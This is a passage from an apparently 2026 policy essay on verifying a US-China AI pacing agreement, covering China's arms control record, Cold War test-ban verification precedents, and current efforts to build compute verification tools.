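| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nothing, though it held its last atmospheric test in 1980 | Never signed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Joined in March 1992 | Stayed out for 24 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed, and hosts monitoring stations | Has not ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Member from the start, with hundreds of inspections | Wanted stronger protection against abusive challenge inspections |
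| Border forces agreement, 1997 | Troop limits and mutual inspections with four neighbors | |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards, 2002 | More reporting to international inspectors | Covers mainly its nuclear trade |
| Biological weapons protocol, negotiated 1995–2001 | Supports a protocol with verification | Resisted routine visits |
| Arms control consultations with the US | One round in November 2023 | Suspended them in July 2024 |
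| Three-way nuclear talks with the US and Russia | A dialogue on nuclear risks, agreed in November 2026 | No limits on its own arsenal |

### From outsider to member

In 1963 the Chinese government called the Limited Test Ban Treaty a fraud that would preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, and proposed a world conference to ban nuclear weapons completely. China also had a practical reason to stay out of the treaty, because it was preparing its first nuclear test, which it conducted in October 1964.

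China attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. The treaty lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. China could have joined in 1968 and kept its bombs, so its objection to superpower control was probably at least partly sincere.

China's position softened after Mao's death. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, offered some of its civilian plants for inspection a few years later, and entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. These steps exposed very little, because China decides which plants to offer and the treaty doesn't require it to give up its weapons.

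An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than its basic inspection agreements do. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring one into force. Its version mainly requires reports on nuclear trade with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it helps inspectors detect violations in other countries more than in China. China also reported its civilian plutonium stock to the IAEA each year until about 2017.

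The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. Inspectors from the OPCW, which oversees the convention, have visited Chinese chemical plants and former weapons sites hundreds of times. Some of these visits serve China's interests, since they concern munitions that the Japanese army abandoned there during the Second World War and that Japan has to destroy. But inspectors also visit ordinary factories with trade secrets to protect. China also takes a visible part in the OPCW's work, and led one of its workshops on AI and chemical safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

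### What China fought for in the test ban talks

China's negotiators set out their objections to intrusive inspection most fully in the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. They accepted a worldwide network of monitoring stations but disputed what could trigger an inspection on Chinese soil and who would approve it.

The United States wanted governments to be able to request an inspection using evidence from their own satellites and other national technical means. China objected that only a few rich countries had such tools and that those countries could use them selectively. It wanted the evidence to come from the shared international network, and proposed adding satellites to that network so countries would rely less on American data.

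In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in the Gulf for weeks until China agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. The searchers found none of the chemicals, and the United States didn't apologize. To Chinese officials, this showed that a powerful state could use faulty intelligence to force an inspection. But the search also cleared China, which refusing it would not have done.

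China wanted each inspection to require approval from two thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 votes. The United States wanted a lower threshold, and in the summer of 1996 the two countries settled on 30. With that threshold, 22 members can block an inspection by voting no or abstaining, compared with 18 under China's proposal and 26 under a simple majority. The final text lets governments use evidence from national technical means, provided they respect other states' sovereignty.

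China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced nuclear test. It says it is still working toward ratification. The US hasn't ratified the treaty either, and it can't take effect until both countries do.

In the talks on a biological weapons protocol, which began in 1995, China again supported verification in principle while trying to limit it. It wanted protection for commercial and military secrets and opposed routine visits to sites where no one had alleged a violation.

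### Nuclear weapons and talks with Washington

In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join nuclear disarmament talks once the two superpowers had stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. The United States and Russia have since cut theirs by roughly 80%. By then China had dropped the 50% figure and was demanding "drastic" reductions, a term it has never defined.

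In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join its nuclear arms control talks with Russia in Vienna. China stayed away, and the American envoy posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to the size of China's.

China and the United States held one round of arms control consultations in November 2023. The following July, China suspended the consultations in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The dispute was unrelated to inspections, and a similar one could interrupt an AI deal however well its verification worked.

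When Trump raised three-way nuclear disarmament again in October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it unfair to expect China to take part on the same footing. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) reported her remarks alongside estimates from the peace research institute SIPRI that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) noted that China has long argued this gap should keep it out of arms talks.

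There are signs that China's position is changing. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. On the morning of the agreement, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. If his account is accurate, China has again specified how large a cut it wants. That cut would leave the US with about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times China's current total.

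However, the three leaders agreed to no limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that the five recognized nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without producing any. A smaller proposal might reveal more about China's attitude. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that Washington was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Chinese and American officials have also met quietly this year about US allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. A visit to the test site could help with that dispute, but an inconclusive one might make it worse.

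### The reasons China gives

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, it followed white papers in 1995 and 2005 and was the first official statement of China's nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public. It may have disappointed readers who hoped for details about the arsenal, though Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that such transparency was never likely.

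China has relied on a few arguments in its documents over the years. One is that the states with the most nuclear weapons have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm, and that the others should join in when conditions are right.

The trade-off between transparency and security is also harder for the weaker side. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can destroy 90% of the missiles it can locate and none of the others. A country with 100 missiles, half of them hidden, would have 55 left after an attack. If inspections revealed all the locations, it would have 10 left. A country with 1,000 missiles would still have 100 left even if the attacker knew where every one was, so it can accept much more openness.

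The argument has weakened as China has built more missiles and hiding them has become harder. SIPRI estimated that China had 290 warheads in 2019, less than half the current figure. In 2021 private analysts using commercial satellite images found several fields of new missile silos in China's western and northern deserts. The analysts couldn't tell how many of the silos held missiles, and China still has reason to keep that number secret.

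In its reports to Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences, China also argues that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about numbers. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it wants the other nuclear powers to promise the same. The satellites that count silos can't confirm such a promise, so it does little to reassure a rival that doubts it. China has taken a similar approach in space, where it and Russia have proposed a ban on weapons in orbit since 2008. Their draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol, which is partly why the US rejects it.

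Finally, China appeals to sovereignty. In practice this has usually meant that China wants an international body to send any inspectors, under rules that apply to everyone, and wants a say in whether they come. It has rarely meant refusing all inspectors.

### Aversion, weakness or a preference for equal rules

Some critics think China will never accept serious inspection. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes their view that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in arms control and would use AI talks mainly as cover for complaints about export controls. China's shifting conditions for nuclear talks support this view, but its record under the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't, unless the critics mean only that China won't let inspectors see what it considers vital, which few great powers willingly allow.

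A second explanation is that China is cautious because it has been weak, and will open up as it gets stronger. The dates partly fit. China rejected the treaties of the 1960s when it had few or no bombs, then joined one regime after another as it grew more secure. It signed the test ban after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. But other things changed too, including China's wish to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. And since 2019 China has more than doubled its arsenal, yet it suspended the consultations with Washington. Perhaps it won't feel secure until the buildup is finished. If so, the talks agreed in Shenzhen might be an early sign that China is opening up, but it is too soon to tell.

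China might instead object mainly to unequal rules and to inspection by a single rival. This would explain why it accepts OPCW inspections but avoids bilateral talks with Washington. But none of the global agreements it has joined limits the number of its nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether China joined because it liked their form or because it had little to lose.

Two other cases help to separate these explanations. In 1997 China signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limits troops near their shared borders and lets each side inspect the other. China and the Soviet Union had fought on that border in 1969, so the agreement shows that China can accept inspection by a former enemy. The agreement wasn't global, and no international agency runs the inspections, but its limits applied equally to forces that were roughly matched.

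The other case is a proposed global ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The same rules would apply to all parties, but the ban would limit how far China's arsenal could grow. China supports negotiations in principle, yet it is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that hasn't declared a halt to production. Before they stopped, the United States and Russia had built up far larger stocks than China's, and Britain and France had made as much as they thought they needed.

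The cases suggest that equal rules make inspection easier for China to accept but aren't enough while it is trying to catch up. That is discouraging for AI, where China is behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This five-to-one gap is smaller than the eight-to-one gap in nuclear warheads, but China could make the same argument that the country with more should go first.

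### Chinese statements on AI limits

Chinese officials and commentators reacted to Amodei's September essay mostly by attacking its motives. Besides the foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering, an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Researchers quoted in the same newspaper were milder. They complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

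These objections concerned chips and fairness, and none ruled out inspections. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, said Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. The tone improved after the September summit, and China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

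China's own proposals for governing AI don't provide for verification between states. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control and giving the UN a central role. An action plan from July 2025 adds detail on standards, data and safety. Neither sets a limit on development that governments could check each other against. China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that Chinese officials present it as a platform for innovation. The organization could in theory take on inspections later, though the US would hardly trust a body that China had set up and hosted.

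A UN inspectorate would fit China's record better, but it would face American objections. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) identifies the role of bodies like the UN as a point of disagreement between the two governments.

### What Chinese scholars accept

Some Chinese scholars go well beyond their government. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University made the most direct case for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026). Dong rejected the common advice to build trust before cooperating, pointing out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. Dong also conceded the American point that a safety pledge "without external verification offers scant reassurance".

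Dong proposes that outside parties run repeatable tests on a model before its release, looking for abilities such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let an outsider confirm such facts without seeing the model's weights. Dong wants the checks to be continuous and independent, and to be designed jointly on the assumption that states might try to evade them.

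Dong also voices the usual Chinese suspicions, accusing the US of using safety terms to shut out competitors and objecting to standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Jointly designed checks would partly address these complaints. But the methods Dong describes all apply to known models, and none would find a hidden data center, which would worry American officials most.

The joint paper that Shih and colleagues published on November 24 is more cautious in tone but broader in scope. Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong are among its twelve authors. By signing it, they accept that verification could make more US-Chinese cooperation possible, and that oversight is a legitimate method alongside technical proof and built-in infrastructure. The paper also calls for research on verification that both countries can trust.

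Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the twelve, had already led a similar effort with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their report for China's World Internet Conference proposed managing the risks of advanced AI through the UN, according to AI Safety in China. About 40 experts from Chinese and international institutions contributed. This work shows that people can discuss verification openly in China, but it is weak evidence about what the government would sign, because scholars there often test ideas that officials aren't ready to endorse.

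It isn't clear which part of the Chinese government would decide whether to accept inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the bodies that know how to test AI models are not the ones with authority. At the first official US-Chinese AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, rather than its arms control department. That channel did not continue under the next American president.

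Smuggled chips would complicate an AI inspection in a way that has no close parallel in the nuclear record. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled American chips make up about a third of China's compute. A full declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and might expose the companies that bought the chips to sanctions. If China left the chips out, it would be cheating from the first day. The US could reduce the temptation to hide them by promising not to punish anyone for chips that China declared by a certain date, but that would reward past smuggling and be hard to defend in Congress.

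### American reluctance to admit inspectors

The United States has limited inspections on its own territory too. Its 1998 law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Any other member could claim similar exemptions, and an inspector who can't use an outside laboratory has to rely more on the host. Still, the US let inspectors watch it destroy its entire declared stockpile, which it finished doing in 2023.

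The United States was more obstructive over biological weapons. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, it rejected the draft protocol. American officials said that the protocol's visits wouldn't catch cheaters and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. China has since called for the talks to resume and blamed Washington for blocking them. China can take this position with little risk of being inspected as long as the US seems likely to keep refusing, so it may be weak evidence of how China would treat inspectors. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that the US would pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, a change from the US position in 2001.

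The US is also becoming more secretive about AI. An executive order from June 2026 set up a process for testing the hacking abilities of the most advanced models. The Asia Society notes that the tests are classified, because publishing the thresholds could reveal American cyber capabilities. A Chinese inspector who asked how the US decides that a model is dangerous would therefore be asking for classified information.

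The US would have to grant at home any access it demanded in China. A right to enter suspected sites at short notice might let Chinese inspectors into data centers run by OpenAI or the National Security Agency. American officials dropped their demand for "anytime anywhere" missile inspections in the 1980s for the same reason, and they might well drop a similar demand for AI.

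## Building verification tools before there is a treaty

Either government can start working on better verification tools without admitting foreign inspectors. Supporters of early research want engineers to develop and test these tools now, so that governments can make a deal later if they decide they need one. Amodo calls this goal "radical optionality". People who disagree about whether a deal would be wise can still agree to fund the research.

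If verification tools aren't built in advance, negotiators will have to use whatever exists when a crisis comes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks an agreement reached today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers. "Pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing, because nobody could check a narrower limit. Harack and colleagues also expect early research to make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk.

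People who argue for building verification tools before there is a treaty often cite nuclear testing, where scientists worked on detection for decades before governments agreed to ban all tests. That work produced good instruments, but it is less clear that having them led governments to agree.

### Project Vela

Project Vela grew out of the Berkner panel's finding in 1959 that better instruments could restore much of the detection capability the Geneva experts had promised. That September the US Defense Department gave the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). One part of the project studied underground explosions, another developed ground-based instruments to detect explosions in space, and a third built satellites.

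Seismology had been a small academic field. Federal support for it rose roughly thirtyfold in about two years, and Vela spent tens of millions of dollars a year on it in the 1960s. The money paid for standard seismographs at about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Vela's scientists also set off seven nuclear explosions for research, including those in the Mississippi salt cavity and in Alaska. The first two satellites went up in October 1963, and ten more followed by 1970.

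ARPA started Vela almost four years before the 1963 test ban existed, although IFP describes it as a project to verify compliance with that treaty. The early start makes Vela a better precedent for AI. Its earthquake studies helped the negotiators by supporting the US decision to demand fewer inspections. Governments also accepted a ban on tests in space before anyone could monitor it well, because Vela's satellites were far enough along to make their schedule credible.

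But Vela didn't cause the treaty. The seismic research was about underground tests, which the treaty didn't cover. Seismographs were much better by 1970, yet governments didn't agree to a complete ban for another quarter of a century.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for sharing seismic data. The group ran three trials:

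| Trial | Scale | What the countries shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Short summaries of each signal, sent over the weather services' network |
| 1991 | 34 countries, about 60 stations | Full recordings, analyzed at four centers |
| From 1995 | Around 60 countries | Continuous data, analyzed at one prototype center near Washington |

The trials exposed problems that would not have shown up in a design on paper. After the 1991 trial, for example, the experts dropped the plan for several data centers and recommended a single one.

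For most of this time there was no treaty for the system to monitor. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 and then gave up. Full negotiations didn't start until 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and took less than three years. The seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system, with 170 stations, closely follows the experts' design. The group had waited 18 years for full negotiations to start, but its work probably saved the negotiators a lot of time.

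A monitoring system can be useful even when the agreement it was built for stalls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force, but its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1988 experiment came out of the dispute over the size of Soviet tests. The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions with a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens reveals the yield. Soviet officials preferred seismographs, which don't require foreigners to be near the weapon.

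Private scientists had already shown that some cooperation was possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up American seismographs near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although the scientists had to switch them off during Soviet tests.

At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods at each other's sites. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two sides then wrote new rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit and signed them in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to 0, more than 16 years after it was signed.

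Of the three programs, this one had the most direct effect on an agreement, because American officials had refused to ratify the limit without better measurements. But the cable method had been available for years. Once both leaders wanted progress, the first test took eight months to organize.

Verification research seems rarely to make governments want a deal, but it can determine what they are able to do once they want one. The opportunity may be short, so the tools have to be nearly ready beforehand. The research can also fail. According to the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

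### The AI effort so far

The AI company employees who signed the July letter were asking for something like Vela. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but not for a slowdown itself. The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools led by the US government, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

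IFP turned the request into a list of projects. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set goals and deadlines, give grants, lend test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data center whose work outsiders could verify. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run their own research programs. Intelligence agencies would get better at finding undeclared data centers, a problem none of the other projects addresses.

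The present effort is tiny by comparison. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The hardware is also expensive:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One advanced AI server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| One full rack | Over $3 million |
| IFP's ideal cluster for building prototypes | Perhaps tens of millions |
| Data center built to protect models from theft (RAND estimate) | $37–50 million for a trial version, $277–345 million at full scale |
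| Budget IFP wants for all of CAISI's work | At least $84 million a year |

One of the few public funding calls was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. Longview, which advises private donors, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total, enough to buy about three AI server racks at most.

The US government's AI safety funding goes mostly to problems other than verification. A new program, AI Forge, gives university researchers access to large amounts of compute, but its three research areas are interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control, and robustness against attack, according to DARPA (2026). IFP recommends that DARPA and the National Science Foundation start verification programs, which suggests that neither has a substantial one yet.

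Work on some verification tools has begun. Alongside its recomputation pilot, Amodo has projects on designing network taps, analyzing power use and wiping a machine's memory. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free access to a test space in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish their results. So far the space holds one cabinet, and Lucid doesn't guarantee that it will contain any AI chips.

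There is no official US-Chinese research program. Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop verification in a way that both can trust, and IFP suggests using their regular AI dialogue to discuss which methods each would accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy institute, proposes sharing methods for detecting dangerous abilities through the official dialogue and, for less sensitive matters, through unofficial talks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of different kinds of joint research and concludes that verification may be one of the more suitable areas, because the work is less likely than some other safety research to advance dangerous capabilities or expose secrets.

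### From a checkable claim to installed equipment

Building a verification tool starts with a claim that someone can check, such as "this data center ran only finished models last month". Engineers can't choose the claim alone, because some tools suit only one kind of rule. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most. Because they haven't decided, Lucid picked three for its first test: where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs, and which model they are running.

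Proposals already differ on what verification tools should measure. The most common is a cap on training operations, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals reveal too little about what a rival is doing, and proposes collecting evidence about individual computing jobs. That would let governments change the rules later without replacing the equipment. It would also make the equipment harder to build, and a narrow tool might be more useful in a crisis if the general one doesn't work.

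The next step is a reference design, meaning a published plan for a complete system that others can copy. The working draft recommends fitting equipment to existing chips, using parts that suppliers already make. According to the draft, political acceptance will probably depend on keeping the equipment's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $3 million rack, those limits are $300,000 and $30,000.

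Outsiders then have to attack the design. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most developed plan for this. Over 18 months, Lucid will fit its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid. The institute's attackers will try to forge attestations, fake power readings, hide network traffic and open the equipment without leaving traces.

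To pass, the system must detect any unauthorized move of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed limit. It must also estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That margin is demanding for a small test but loose for a treaty. At a site like Horinger, running at 40% of its top speed, a 10% error could hide a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about six months. Lucid will therefore need its other checks to catch what the power readings miss.

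Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that recomputation methods had advanced much faster than the work needed to deploy them. The security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites were all "not on track", and nobody had started attacking complete recomputation systems.

IFP would turn the attacks into a contest. Each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others and install its checks. It could then win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. National AI institutes could enter, and a Chinese institute's entry would come close to a joint test.

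A full joint test would follow the pattern of 1988. Each country would bring its own instruments to the other's data center and try to identify which of several jobs broke an agreed rule. Both could use Nvidia's H200 chip, which the US has approved for sale to China, and train a published model that contains no secrets. Nobody has announced such a test.

### Why installation sets the schedule

Installation can take longer than all the other steps. Ansari estimates that meters built into chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 if work on them began in January 2027. This is why Longview preferred firmware updates and equipment that fits existing chips over new chip designs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* aims for installation within weeks or months, but only once suppliers have a tested design and can make enough of the parts.

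Large monitoring networks can take decades to install. Thirty years after countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, about one in ten of the 337 stations and laboratories planned to monitor it still hasn't been certified. Many of those sites are remote or in countries that won't cooperate, so AI data centers should be easier to equip, but there are many more of them.

Some preparations also lose value quickly if they start late. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, that no chips wear out, and that a registry records every new chip from the factory onward. (The doubling rate is illustrative.) If two countries sign a deal in three years, the compute missing from the registry will depend heavily on when the registry began:

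| Registry starts | Share of compute not in the registry when the deal starts |
|---|---|
| Now | 12.5% |
| In one year | 25% |
| In two years | 50% |
| With the deal | 100% |

Inspectors would have to trace unregistered chips through old sales records, and smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace this way. A registry needs little new technology, so delay would be mostly a political choice. IFP recommends one for American chips with or without a deal, because it would also help enforce export controls. But China might be less willing to accept a registry run for that purpose as a neutral verification tool.

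### Objections to starting early

A successful test on 16 chips could make a deal look safer than it is and mislead governments, much as the Geneva experts' estimates did in 1958. Lucid warns that nobody knows how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system can't detect undeclared chips and isn't good enough for a treaty, but politicians who want a deal may not repeat those warnings.

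The best protection is to let hostile experts test the tools and to publish the failures. In the Geneva case, new test results exposed the problems within months. But a test reveals only the flaws that one team found, and a state could build a copy of a published system and practice attacks in secret. The working draft argues that a cheater would have to defeat every layer of the installed system each time, while the monitors would have to catch it only once. This is a good answer if the layers fail for different reasons. IFP wants intelligence agencies to join the testing, which would make the attacks more realistic, but an agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying.

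Research can also become an excuse for delay. The Group of Scientific Experts met for two decades, during which governments carried out hundreds of nuclear tests. The research probably didn't cause the delay, since the Reagan administration had other reasons to keep testing, but it let governments appear to be working on the problem. Delay could do more harm in AI. At the four-month doubling rate that Anthropic reported in June, AI models would be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long at the end of an 18-month trial as at the start.

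One reply is to set deadlines and start with rules that inspectors can already check, such as limits on where large clusters may operate. Research on verification can also remove an excuse for not slowing down. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying it would support a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and Bessent saying in September, "We can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't. Both positions would be harder to hold if a working verification method existed, although Bessent might find another reason.

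Civil liberties advocates have grounds to worry that equipment that lets a foreign inspector check a data center could also help a government watch its own companies and citizens. IFP argues that the lack of privacy-preserving checks is a danger because it leaves governments with more intrusive oversight. Longview prioritized designs that protect privacy, for example by revealing which country a chip is in but not its exact location. But it also invited proposals for chips that slow down or lose functions without a valid license. Such chips would give whoever issued the licenses power over every user, which a verification deal doesn't require.

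The current designs handle privacy differently. Lucid's system never stores full network traffic. The working draft would have operators keep records of each job's inputs and outputs so that inspectors could later examine them with better software. The records would stay inside the facility, but they would include customers' conversations, which the operator's own government could order it to hand over. A law limiting access would help in the United States but would offer much less protection in a country where courts can't overrule the government.

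Finally, joint research could leak sensitive knowledge to a rival. A team that attacks American chips will find weaknesses in them, and publishing those weaknesses could help thieves as well as engineers. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control, but limits the proposal to those subjects because of China's record of taking foreign technology. Verification research falls between openly shareable safety work and military secrets. It includes methods that are fairly safe to share, such as detecting training from power use, and others that aren't, such as extracting a chip's secret key.

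This problem was harder in the 1988 experiment, because an American cable close to a Soviet bomb could have picked up clues to the bomb's design. The two sides agreed on devices that blocked the revealing part of the signal. A joint AI test could avoid most of the risk by using older chips and published models, and by giving the manufacturer time to fix flaws before anyone published them. But the two governments would then learn less about how the checks perform on their newest systems, which a deal would cover.

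## How expected advances in verification change the choice today

A government that expects good verification tools within two years might put off a deal until they are ready, or hurry to improve its position before a deal fixes where everyone stands. If it expects the tools to take ten years, waiting for them is much the same as racing.

### The value of keeping a deal possible

Suppose a research program has a chance $s$ of producing working tools in time. If it succeeds, there is a chance $w$ that both governments then want a deal, which would be worth $B$. The program is worth funding as long as it costs less than

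$$s \times w \times B$$

With $s = 0.4$, $w = 0.15$ and $B = 100$ (illustrative numbers), the break-even cost is 6. A program that cost 3 would be a good investment, even though it would have only a 6% chance of leading to a deal. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to do something later whether or not you end up doing it.

$B$ should count only what the tools add. If the governments would otherwise respond to a crisis by agreeing to shut down data centers, a cruder deal worth 70, the tools add 30 and the break-even cost falls to 1.8. But working tools might also make governments more willing to sign. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. If tools raised $w$ to 0.3, the program would be worth 12.

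*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this reasoning to a country that is already racing. It recommends a dedicated verification project at a US Department of Energy national laboratory, so that the US government could still switch to a coordinated delay if it and China both became alarmed.

Governments could also lose the option of restraint before the tools are ready. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. For example, a state that refuses inspections can change its mind, and governments could track down hidden chips with great effort, but discovering better training methods or creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing the option for good, the value of the program worth 6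 falls to 4.9 if the tools take two years, and to 3.5 if they take five.

Barnett doubts that anyone could recognize the point of no return in advance, and so wants governments to start preserving the option of a shutdown now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also linked to MIRI, goes further and advises against merely keeping a shutdown possible, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and might not become clearer in time.

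### How quickly a compute cap wears out

While engineers build the tools, the thing they have to detect gets smaller. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a run that needs $C_0$ operations today will need

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

after $t$ years. With $g = 3$, a run of $10^{26}$ operations shrinks to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. Chips also improve, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly gain in performance per watt. Together, these trends would cut the power for a 100-day run from about 38 MW to 1.6 MW in two years, far below the 10 MW or so at which satellites reliably spot a site.

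Estimates of $g$ vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a rate of 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two others, and all three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

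The higher estimates are meant to include more of what a cheater could use. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10 once later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that another developer has already reached. That may be the most relevant measure for a secret project trying to reach a known danger level, though 60 is at the high end of published estimates.

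Today, a 100-day run needs about 29,000 chips to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The next table shows how many chips a run of the same length would need in the future to reach the ability that takes that many operations today. It doesn't account for improvements in the chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it needs only 10,000 chips | Chips after two years | Chips after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
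| 2-fold | 18 months | 7,200 | 900 |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 3,200 | 120 |
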